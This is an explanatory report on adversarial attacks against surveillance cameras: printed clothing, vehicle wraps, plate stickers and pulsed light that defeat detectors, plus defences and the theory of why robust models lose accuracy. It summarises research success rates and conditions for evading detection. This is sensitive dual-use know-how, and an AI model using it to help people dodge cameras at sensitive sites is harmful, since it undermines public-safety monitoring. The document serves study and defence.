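The operator sets the detection threshold. Lowering it is a simple defence that helps the detector find more people in patterned clothes, but the detector then also mistakes more shadows and lamp posts for people in ordinary footage. The threshold also affects published results, because a pattern that hides someone at a threshold of 0.5 may fail at 0.25.

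### A moving person under a high camera

Many earlier adversarial clothing patterns worked on single images taken from street level. A camera on a pole points down, so the wearer's chest appears shorter and the head and shoulders cover part of it. As the person walks, the cloth folds, their arms swing across the pattern, and their size in the image changes. The camera also records the person many times a second, and a few successful detections may be enough for the software to pick up their track again.

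In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern for these conditions. They computed it using flat photographs, single views of a simulated person in patterned clothes, and short simulated sequences of the same person moving. For the sequences, they penalised the pattern more when the detector found the person after a long run of misses than after a short one. This favours patterns that keep someone hidden over patterns that hide them intermittently. They also smoothed the joins between repeats of the pattern, because some defences detect sharp edges.

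For the physical tests, the researchers printed the clothes and used a Hikvision surveillance camera, 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, to film people wearing them. They counted a miss when the detector gave the wrong label, scored the person at 0.5 or less, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the person's true position. In the main test, YOLO-v5, a common detector, missed the person in 392 of 525 images, or 74.7% (the paper gives 74.8%), and the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.39.

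The group also filmed ten videos of people moving in six ways. The table shows the percentage of people detected when wearing ordinary clothes, either of two earlier patterns (AdvTexture and AdvReal), or the new pattern.

| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AdvTexture | 8.4 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 16.8 |
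| AdvReal | 14.4 | 23.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 12.5 |
| AdvSerial | 8.7 | 17.6 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 7.5 |

AdvTexture worked as well as AdvSerial when the wearer stood still. AdvSerial, the newer pattern, did better when the wearer moved, but the comparison may favour it. The researchers generated AdvSerial using the same detector as in this test, while their policy was to use earlier patterns as their designers had released them.

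Pedestrians are usually walking, and the detector still found a walker in more than a third of frames. The camera recorded 25 frames a second. If each frame were an independent attempt, someone standing still would escape detection for a whole second about 10% of the time, and a walker about once in 60,000 attempts. Successive frames are not independent, just as a car's successive views of a sign are not, so a walker's true chance of escaping for a second is higher than that, but much lower than the 64% chance of escaping in a single frame.

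The effect of such gaps depends on the tracker, the software that links detections into a path. Huang and colleagues tested four trackers. With DeepSort, which relies on the detector, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds at 25 frames a second, and tracking failures rose from 8% to 57%. Failures rose from 8% to 89% with ByteTrack, and from 15% to 29% with QDTrack, which compares a person's appearance over time. With SiamRPN++, which matches each frame against an initial picture of its target and does not use a detector, they rose only from 5% to 6%. A city could therefore limit the damage by choosing a different tracker, without retraining the detector, though SiamRPN++ has to be given its target first.

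All the physical results above come from white-box attacks, but an attacker in the street would seldom know which detector a city runs. The group also computed the pattern on YOLO-v2, a model from 2017, and tested it on later ones. YOLO-v8n still found 64% of wearers, YOLO-v10n 67% and YOLO-v12n, the newest, 92%. The results for Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a different design, are hard to reconcile. One comparison gives a 79% success rate for a pattern computed on YOLO-v2, while the transfer tests give 4% to 30% for patterns computed on YOLO models.

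The patterns also worked less well on printed clothes than in simulation. In one simulation, the pattern hid people almost every time at camera angles of up to 60 degrees, and at least 95% of the time from behind. On real clothes, patterns for YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3 almost never worked from some angles behind the wearer. In a second simulation, with the camera looking down at 60 degrees in sunshine, the patterns worked only 29% to 46% of the time. On a clear night, the detector missed 54% to 79% of people wearing the patterns, compared with 31% of people in ordinary clothes.

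The researchers paid less attention to defences. NapGuard, which looks for adversarial patches, flagged AdvSerial in one of 525 images, compared with 352 for AdvReal and 378 for another earlier pattern. They suggest overlapping cameras, steeper camera angles and software that combines evidence over longer periods. The advice on angles is doubtful because it starts at 45 degrees, and the pattern worked well up to 60 degrees in the first simulation. They leave adversarial training to future work, so they don't report how many ordinary pedestrians a detector trained to resist the pattern would miss, or how many false alarms it would raise.

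### Thirty-one million simulated trials

The best-known attempt outside universities is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City. He wants to stop software from recognising people, faces and vehicles by printing patterns on clothes and car bodies. His system generates a pattern, tests it on computer-vision models, and changes it whenever a model still recognises the subject. Fast Company Middle East reports that the system had run 31.7 million such tests by August 2026, all of them digital.

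Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian news report, lists the project's own caveats, which are more informative than that total. The project simulated the printing of the pattern and the camera's view of it, and it had full access to the models' parameters. Its best result on a detector taken from an installed camera was 148 misses in 240 attempts (61.7%), compared with 90% on YOLOv5. These tests used a threshold of 0.25, stricter than the 0.5 that Huang and colleagues used, but they did not cover a real shirt that creases, fades and moves as its wearer walks.

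According to Assodigitale, Swearingen has not shown that any single pattern defeats all eleven models he tested, though some coverage suggests that his clothes do. Someone who passes several cameras running different software needs one garment that works on all of them. Reports also disagree on what the eleven models are. Assodigitale lists plate readers made by Flock, a US company that sells cameras to police, and body cameras made by Axon. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, a Hebrew news report, describes eleven open-source models, some of them similar to those in commercial products. If Srugim is right, the results are weak evidence about the commercial products, because a pattern that defeats one model may not defeat a similar one.

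Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but finds significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), Schneier worries that the whole market for such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Swearingen has withheld his strongest patterns, which makes independent testing harder. Srugim reports that he did so to stop camera companies from training their models on them. His concern is reasonable, since the designer of CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair from 2010 that confused face detectors, now warns that his original looks no longer work.

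If an adversarial pattern hides a person from a detector, an officer who watches the footage will still see the person, and the city can run a different detector over the recording later. Such patterns therefore interfere with automatic alerts and searches much more than with the work of investigators who already know which hour of video to watch.

### What tests on plate readers have shown

A number-plate reader first finds the plate in the picture and then recognises its characters. An attacker can try to make it miss the plate or misread the characters. Benn Jordan, a musician and technologist, demonstrated both with faint patterns that leave the plate readable to people. DeFlockILM's *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026), an article by a group campaigning against Flock cameras in Wilmington, North Carolina, explains his work and names the software he fooled as YOLOv8 and OpenALPR.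 It gives no success rates and describes no test on a police camera in service.

Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media publicly tested one of his patterns on a Flock camera on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past the camera. According to the project, the camera recorded the car but raised no alert. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, as TechSpot reports.

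The test does not firmly establish that the wrap worked. A missing alert is evidence of this only if the same camera would have raised one for the same car without the wrap, and nobody has published the camera's alert logs. The pattern covered the bodywork but not the plate, so it was an attempt to stop the software from recognising the vehicle rather than to make it misread the plate.

Plate readers also make mistakes without any attacker. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions that Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. That figure may not hold elsewhere. At that rate, most single passes would produce a failed reading, with or without a pattern. To show that a pattern has an effect, a tester would have to drive the same car past the same camera many times, wrapped and unwrapped,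 at different speeds and in different light, and publish every reading.

### The law, and who counts as the adversary

The laws that apply to these patterns are mainly general rules about number plates. North Carolina requires plates to be legible and unobstructed, and DeFlockILM warns its supporters that a pattern on a plate is almost certainly illegal there, even if people can still read the plate. The group considers a pattern that makes a plate scan as a different number to be exactly what the law is meant to prevent. Because such a rule applies however the pattern works, legislators can prohibit adversarial inputs on plates without having to define them.

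The legal status of wraps and clothes is less clear. The security blogger Graham Cluley notes that Swearingen left the plate uncovered because obscuring it is illegal, and that it remains to be seen whether a printed pattern on the bodywork could become an offence. A ban would be hard to draft, because a bold print on a shirt or a van is ordinary unless someone can prove what it does to a particular model. The EU's AI law also limits how the cameras are used. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from identifying people in real time in public places by their faces or other biometric features, with a few exceptions.

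Operators see people who evade these systems as attackers, while privacy campaigners see the camera network as the threat. Huang and colleagues take the operators' view, describing their pattern as a security risk to surveillance and transport infrastructure. Srugim adds that criminals could use such patterns to avoid recognition at sensitive sites. Swearingen, by contrast, describes the patterns as a way to opt out. He started his project after staying away from a protest because he feared that cameras would track the people there. Plate readers can also endanger innocent drivers. Cluley reports that wrong matches have led police to stop some at gunpoint.

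Not all campaigners favour evasion. DeFlockILM argues that a single altered plate only draws attention to its owner, and urges residents to map the cameras and challenge the contracts that pay for them. Schneier's article quotes a commentator named Bell, who accepts that the clothes are untested but values them as a visible sign of resistance, which they can be even if every camera recognises the wearer.

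The disagreement affects what a city should defend. A detector that counts crowds or spots people on a motorway serves a safety purpose, and a protester wearing patterned clothes to avoid surveillance could unintentionally disappear from that system too. Making the detector harder to fool protects the wearer when it is used for safety but exposes them when it is used for surveillance. Which matters more depends on what the city does with the detections, how long it keeps them and who may search them, none of which a robustness score measures.

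### Pulses of light that spoil the picture

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts the image before it reaches the detector. Clothing patterns, by contrast, exploit the detector itself, so an operator can try to counter them by retraining it. Many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas by taking short and long exposures in quick succession and combining them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. This works only if the lighting stays steady between exposures. A pulsing light can make the exposures inconsistent, and the camera's software may then combine them into an image that is too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera but no access to it.

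The group tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, from 2 metres away. With a Wyze home-security camera, 33.7% of frames were at least 80% darker than frames taken under a steady light of the same strength, compared with 50.0% for an iPhone 16 Pro. Images from an onn security camera kept their overall brightness, but the contrast between the target and its background fell by 48.8%. Several other cameras produced brighter images.

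On the Wyze camera, the pulsed-light attack left the picture only a little darker than an ordinary night-time view. Median brightness was 9.0 under the pulses, 11.2 with no added light and 68.2 under steady light, so the comparison with steady light exaggerates the darkening. In all ten trials with pulsed light, the camera still reacted as though visibility were poor and turned on its spotlight or infrared light. It never did so in ten trials with steady light or ten with randomly timed flashes.

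Some of the damage may not come from combining exposures. A camera that took only single exposures also lost at least 50% of its brightness in about 30% of frames, although very few darkened by 80%. The attack also needs darkness and a short distance. In simulations from 4 metres away, the strongest light reduced brightness by 80.2% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in daylight, and the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres. Domeke and colleagues did not test a municipal camera or measure whether a pedestrian detector or plate reader failed on the corrupted images.

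Retraining a detector on damaged images might help it cope with lower contrast, but cannot restore a plate or person missing from the image. The group's proposed defence works inside the camera. It compares the exposures, discards one that is abnormally bright or dark, and builds the image from the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

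In these tests, the attacker corrupted only the longest of three exposures and did not adapt to the defence. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, but a camera running at 25 frames a second has only 40 milliseconds for each, though the code was not optimised. On real streets, headlights or lightning could make the camera discard a good exposure, which would reduce image quality even with no attacker present. A city could not install this defence itself, because it belongs in the manufacturer's software. Turning HDR off would avoid the problem but worsen the picture at night and against bright backgrounds. A city buying new cameras could choose a type that captures bright and dark detail at the same moment, which the researchers do not expect this attack to affect.

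### Protecting software that flags unusual events

The clearest measurements of how much a defence reduces performance in surveillance come from video anomaly detection. These systems score how unusual each frame looks, so that staff watching hundreds of cameras can turn to a fight or a crash. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to this task in *FrameShield*.

Training a model to resist attacks is difficult because people usually label whole videos rather than individual frames. A typical model learns by comparing the highest frame score in a video with the video's label. If engineers attack the model during training, the attack alters only the frame with the highest score, so the model doesn't learn to resist attacks on the other frames. A real attacker can alter every frame, raising the scores of normal frames and lowering those of abnormal ones.

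FrameShield therefore needs a label for every part of a video. It first trains a model in the ordinary way and uses the model's predictions as labels for the abnormal videos. Many of these labels are wrong, so the researchers add artificial anomalies by distorting an object in a normal video and moving it along an odd path. They know exactly which frames contain these anomalies. The model then trains on attacked versions of all the videos.

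The group measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure near zero means the attacker has almost reversed the ranking. The table compares FrameShield with whichever undefended model did best on unaltered footage. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps, and all figures are percentages.

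| Collection of footage | Best undefended model, clean | Same model, attacked | FrameShield, clean | FrameShield, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.7 | 5.8 | 97.1 | 81.3 |
| ShanghaiTech | 98.1 | 8.4 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| TAD | 92.9 | 3.0 | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| UCF-Crime | 88.0 | 8.2 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| MSAD | 86.8 | 6.5 | 78.9 | 76.2 |

FrameShield loses about 8 to 9 points on clean footage in four of the five collections, and 1.6 in the fifth. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models rather than the defence. Compared with a basic undefended model, FrameShield loses between 0.5 and 5.7 points on four collections and gains 4.8 on UCSD Ped2. It resisted stronger attacks reasonably well. On UCF-Crime, an adapted version of AutoAttack lowered its score under attack from 78.7% to 72.1%.

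In FrameShield, adding the artificial anomalies to a version trained only on guessed labels lowered clean scores by 1.7 to 3.1 points on three collections, and raised attacked scores by 4 to 12 points. Nafez and colleagues justify training on the model's own guesses by drawing on TRADES, a training objective that balances accuracy on clean inputs against how far an attack can move the model's answers. But the loss they define for FrameShield's training is ordinary cross-entropy on attacked videos, so the scores in the table do not measure the effect of switching to TRADES.

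FrameShield is weak at finding the abnormal part of a video, which matters to operators. The overall scores obscure this because they include many entirely normal videos, which are easier to rank. On only the videos that contained an anomaly, FrameShield's clean score was 60.1% on UCF-Crime and 50.9% on TAD, the latter no better than guessing. Under attack, these scores fell to 53.4% and 30.0%. The undefended models also did poorly on these videos, with clean scores of at most 69.3% and 65.8%.

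FrameShield also used a very small perturbation budget, half a brightness step instead of the usual 8. Training on ShanghaiTech with budgets of one or two steps reduced performance on clean footage almost to the level of guessing. Ordinary video files store brightness in whole steps, so rounding would tend to erase a half-step change. An attacker would probably have to break into the processing system and alter the video after it is decoded. FrameShield's results therefore don't show how well an anomaly detector would work against printed clothing or pulsed light, which change the picture by far more than half a step.

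## Why a more robust model can be less accurate

Adversarial training usually makes an image model less accurate on unaltered inputs, and FrameShield's lower scores on clean footage fit this pattern. Researchers disagree about the reason. Some argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict in the data itself, so that no training method could deliver both. Others blame limited data, weak training methods or the way the field defines robustness. The cause matters to a city because more footage or a better training method could reduce a loss caused by limited data or weak training, but could not remove a conflict in the data itself.

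### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. A model has to guess a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. The model also sees many weak features, each a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly in the label's direction. Suppose there are a hundred weak features and the mean is 0.3. A single weak feature then has the right sign only about 62% of the time.

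Averaging the hundred weak features keeps the mean at 0.3 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, because independent errors partly cancel. The average has the wrong sign only if it is at least three standard deviations from its mean, so a model that relies on it is about 99.9% accurate on clean data. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.6 against the label moves the mean from 0.3 to −0.3, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, since 1 − 0.6 is still positive. A model that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is almost 5 points lower than the first model's.

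Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the conflict. Tsipras and his co-authors prove that

if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is how often the strong feature agrees with the label. With p at 95%, the multiplier is 19. A model with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature achieves alone.

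The multiplier reflects how often the strong and weak features disagree. In ordinary data they disagree on about 5% of inputs, when the strong feature is wrong. A model with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the features disagree on 95% of inputs, because the strong feature is still right but the weak ones look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The model cannot distinguish these inputs from ordinary disagreements, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which gives the right label for at most 19% of all inputs. In the other 5%, both the strong and weak features point to the wrong label.

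The bound applies to every model, however much training data it has. It assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, that the weak features are independent of one another given the label, and that the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least twice its mean. That shift can be tiny. With 10,000 weak features that each have a mean of 0.03, averaging them works just as well, and a shift of 0.06 reverses the result. The theorem proves that robustness and accuracy must conflict on some data, but it doesn't establish whether they must conflict on photographs or sensor readings.

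### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for something like the weak features in real images. They define a feature as any number that a model can compute from an input, and distinguish two properties:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of ( minimum over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of y · f(x + δ) ) > 0

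Here f(x) is the feature's value on input x, y is the label, +1 or −1, and δ is the attacker's change. A useful feature tends to agree with the label, and a robustly useful one still tends to agree after the worst change within the budget. In the example above, each weak feature averages 0.3 before the attack and −0.3 after it, so it is useful but fragile. The strong feature averages 0.9 before and 0.3 after, so it is robustly useful. Ordinary training uses any feature that reduces the loss, whether or not it is robust.

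To test whether photographs contain useful but fragile features, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them. For example, they might slightly change a photograph of a dog until an undefended model classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". The resulting images looked mislabelled to a person. The researchers trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original images and about 10% for guessing.

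In that version the researchers chose the new labels at random. In a harder version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labelled "cat", for example, a model that learned from visible shapes would mistake ordinary dogs for cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the faint changes must have carried information that helps to recognise real cats. If adversarial training teaches a model to ignore that information, a loss of clean accuracy is unsurprising.

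Robust models seem to rely on different features from undefended ones. Tsipras and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected a model's loss. For adversarially trained models, these pixels followed edges and other features that people notice, while for undefended models they looked like noise.

Later papers question what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which a real feature should also help a model learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights, rather than any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such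 attacks exist. Removing such a blind spot need not reduce accuracy, because it contains no information about the label.

Even where fragile features are the cause, the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile model, while adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust one.

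### Choosing the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method, TRADES, that lets engineers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack were therefore on images that it classified correctly when unaltered.

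TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of ( L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) )

The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the model's answer on the unaltered input, f(x), with the correct label y. The second compares f(x) with f(x′), the model's answer on the worst altered version of the input. It penalises the model for changing its answer, even if the original answer was wrong, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry and colleagues' objective combines the two aims in a single term.

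The weight 1/λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. When it is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. When it is very high, the model can achieve a low training loss by giving every input the same answer, which is stable but useless. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of 1/λ and attacked it with 20-step PGD at the usual budget of about 8 brightness steps. Accuracies are percentages.

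| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by about 18. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only about 6. The loss also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, increasing the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, from 99.41% to 99.16%, and raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%.

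A cruder way to adjust the balance is to mix unaltered images into adversarial training. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on an even mix of unaltered and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective gives the tightest bound of its kind that holds for all possible data. This justifies the method, but does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict on any particular set of images. One of their results suggests that the training method contributes to the conflict. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' model reached 87.3% and 47.0% under the same test. TRADES was slightly better on both measures, so the older model had not reached the limit of what the data allowed.

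### How far apart the classes are

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that human vision suggests a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because people barely notice the changes that fool a model. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that models outperform people on some image tests, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with good accuracy, but leaves open whether it is compatible with the highest accuracy.

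Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked at the data instead. If two images from different classes are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same picture, no model can classify both correctly under attack. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can do this only if no pixel differs by more than 2ε between the two images. The researchers therefore searched four image collections for the closest pairs with different labels, measuring distance by the pixel that differs most. The table converts their results to steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

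| Image collection | Usual attack budget | Closest pair within the training images | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

In every collection, the closest pair of images from different classes is more than twice the budget apart, once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed from the last two. Yang and colleagues prove that if images in different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands any change of up to r. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest image. Changing an image by up to r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its own class is still at least as near. At CIFAR-10's distance of 54 steps, such a classifier would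 withstand changes of up to 27, over three times the usual budget.

The proof assumes that the classifier knows every image that could belong to each class, but the measurements cover only a collection of images. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every cat in the training set and even further from every dog. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on all possible images, though they expect very close pairs to be rare.

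The example with a hundred weak features shows how serious this limitation is. The attacker shifts features by 0.6, so the classes count as separated if inputs with opposite labels always differ by more than 1.2 in at least one feature. The chance that two random inputs with opposite labels fail to differ by that much is below one in 10²⁴. A collection of 50,000 such inputs would therefore almost certainly pass the separation test, even though Tsipras and colleagues proved that no model can be both highly accurate and robust on this data. The test compares individual inputs, so it would miss this conflict between accuracy and robustness, which comes from how the features are distributed.

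Separation means that a perfect score under attack is possible in principle on the standard test images. Yang and colleagues also built trial networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the collections, which shows that neural networks can represent a classifier of this kind. They leave open how to train one that works on new images. Networks trained with the robust methods they tested, including TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap and improved accuracy on test images both with and without an attack.

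### Losses from limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues found one way robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect model exists and every training label is correct. A small calculation like theirs shows how. Suppose the right forecast of a delay is A + 2C, where A, B and C are readings from three road sensors, measured as departures from normal. The only training example has C at 1, the others at zero and a delay of 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method picks the smallest, which are 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C.

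A second correct example has A and B both at 1, C at zero and a delay of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C. The weight for A is now halfway to its true value, but the weight for B, which was correct, is now wrong. If B has a variance of 10 and A has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because there is too little data to show whether A or B caused the delay. A third example in which only B changed would determine all three weights and remove the error.

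Adversarial training also adds examples, which are altered inputs with their original labels. The researchers suggest that these can distort a model in the same way, and that the loss of accuracy should shrink as data increases. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between undefended and adversarially trained networks did narrow with more labelled images.

Tsipras and colleagues had found a seemingly opposite effect. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits, but with more images it produced less accurate models than ordinary training. This may explain why Goodfellow and colleagues saw a small improvement on digits in 2014. The two findings could describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which the accuracy gap for a weak attacker first grows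 with more data and then disappears. If the attacker can make changes large enough to alter the correct answer, the gap never closes.

If limited data is the problem, unlabelled images can help. In robust self-training, engineers train an ordinary model on labelled images and use it to label a much larger unlabelled collection. They then adversarially train a robust model on both sets. The ordinary model's labels keep the robust model's answers close to the ordinary model's accurate ones on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy for linear models with noise-free data and unlimited unlabelled inputs. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, it reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

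| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary training with the extra images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images raised the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7. Its clean accuracy was still 4.6 points below that of an ordinary model that also used the extra images, which is the fairest comparison. The experiment cannot show whether more data would close this gap. Cities with camera networks have plenty of unlabelled footage that an ordinary model could label, but those labels will be less reliable for rare events.

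The loss of accuracy also depends on what the attacker can change. When the attack rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them slightly, robust training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 94.6% to 95.0% and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. Self-training raised these to 95.8% and 75.1%. Ordinary photographs also vary in angle and position, so learning to cope with those changes helps on unaltered images.

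### What counts as an error

Some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from how robustness is defined. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with inputs on a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A model that always answers "positive" has a natural and a robust error of 50%, so it counts as more robust than the perfect classifier.

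In this example, an attacker who moves an input into the next stripe also changes its correct class, and the perfect classifier outputs that new class. The usual definition counts this as a mistake because it compares every answer with the label of the original input.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) shows more generally that, under the usual definition of robustness, even a model that knew the true probability of every label for every input would not be the most robust one possible. Pang and colleagues consider this mismatch one of the essential reasons for the trade-off. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's answer on an altered input with the true probabilities for that altered input, so the most accurate model is also the most robust by definition. In practice, engineers have to estimate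 those probabilities from data.

The correction makes sense when an attack changes the correct answer. If someone repaints a 3 on a house as an 8, a model that reads 8 is right. But a stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign. In the example with a hundred weak features, the attacker makes those features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The accurate model's answer is then the best guess from what it sees, so it would count as robust under SCORE even though the answer is wrong. False readings that imitate real congestion cause the same problem in traffic forecasts. A new definition can stop training from penalising correct answers, but it cannot recover information that the attacker has disguised.

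The definition of robustness should still include the correct label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that a model that always predicts one class is perfectly consistent, although its accuracy may be no better than guessing. The paper mainly argues that where classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable for any model, and these limit the robust accuracy a certified defence can achieve.

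### Evidence from 2026

Recent work examines how much of the accuracy loss better training could avoid. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but that an attacker could push across the decision boundary with a tenth of the usual budget. During adversarial training, they reduced the changes to these images to a tenth of the budget or to zero. Robust accuracy barely changed, and a suitable choice of reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the changes to the other images severely weakened the defence. Some of the usual accuracy loss therefore seems to bring no protection, because it comes from training on borderline images that contribute little to robustness.

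The group also analysed a mathematical model with two bell-shaped classes. In this model, the gap between ordinary and robust learning grows with the number of input features, d, and roughly √d additional unlabelled examples can close it. This supports the limited-data explanation, but only for data on which a model can be both accurate and robust given enough examples. It does not contradict the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns data on which no model can be both.

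Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, looked inside the network for the conflict between robustness and accuracy. When they adversarially trained a large image model pretrained on other photographs, 5% of its parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient, which determines how training changes the model. They propose updating only those parameters. Setting them to zero in a trained model cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the selected parameters also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the model needs them for ordinary recognition as well as for resisting attacks.

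## 186 defended image classifiers compared with undefended ones

Papers on adversarial training usually report a defended model's clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network is without the defence. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 percentage points or 10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended image classifiers with the same networks undefended.

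### Where the figures come from

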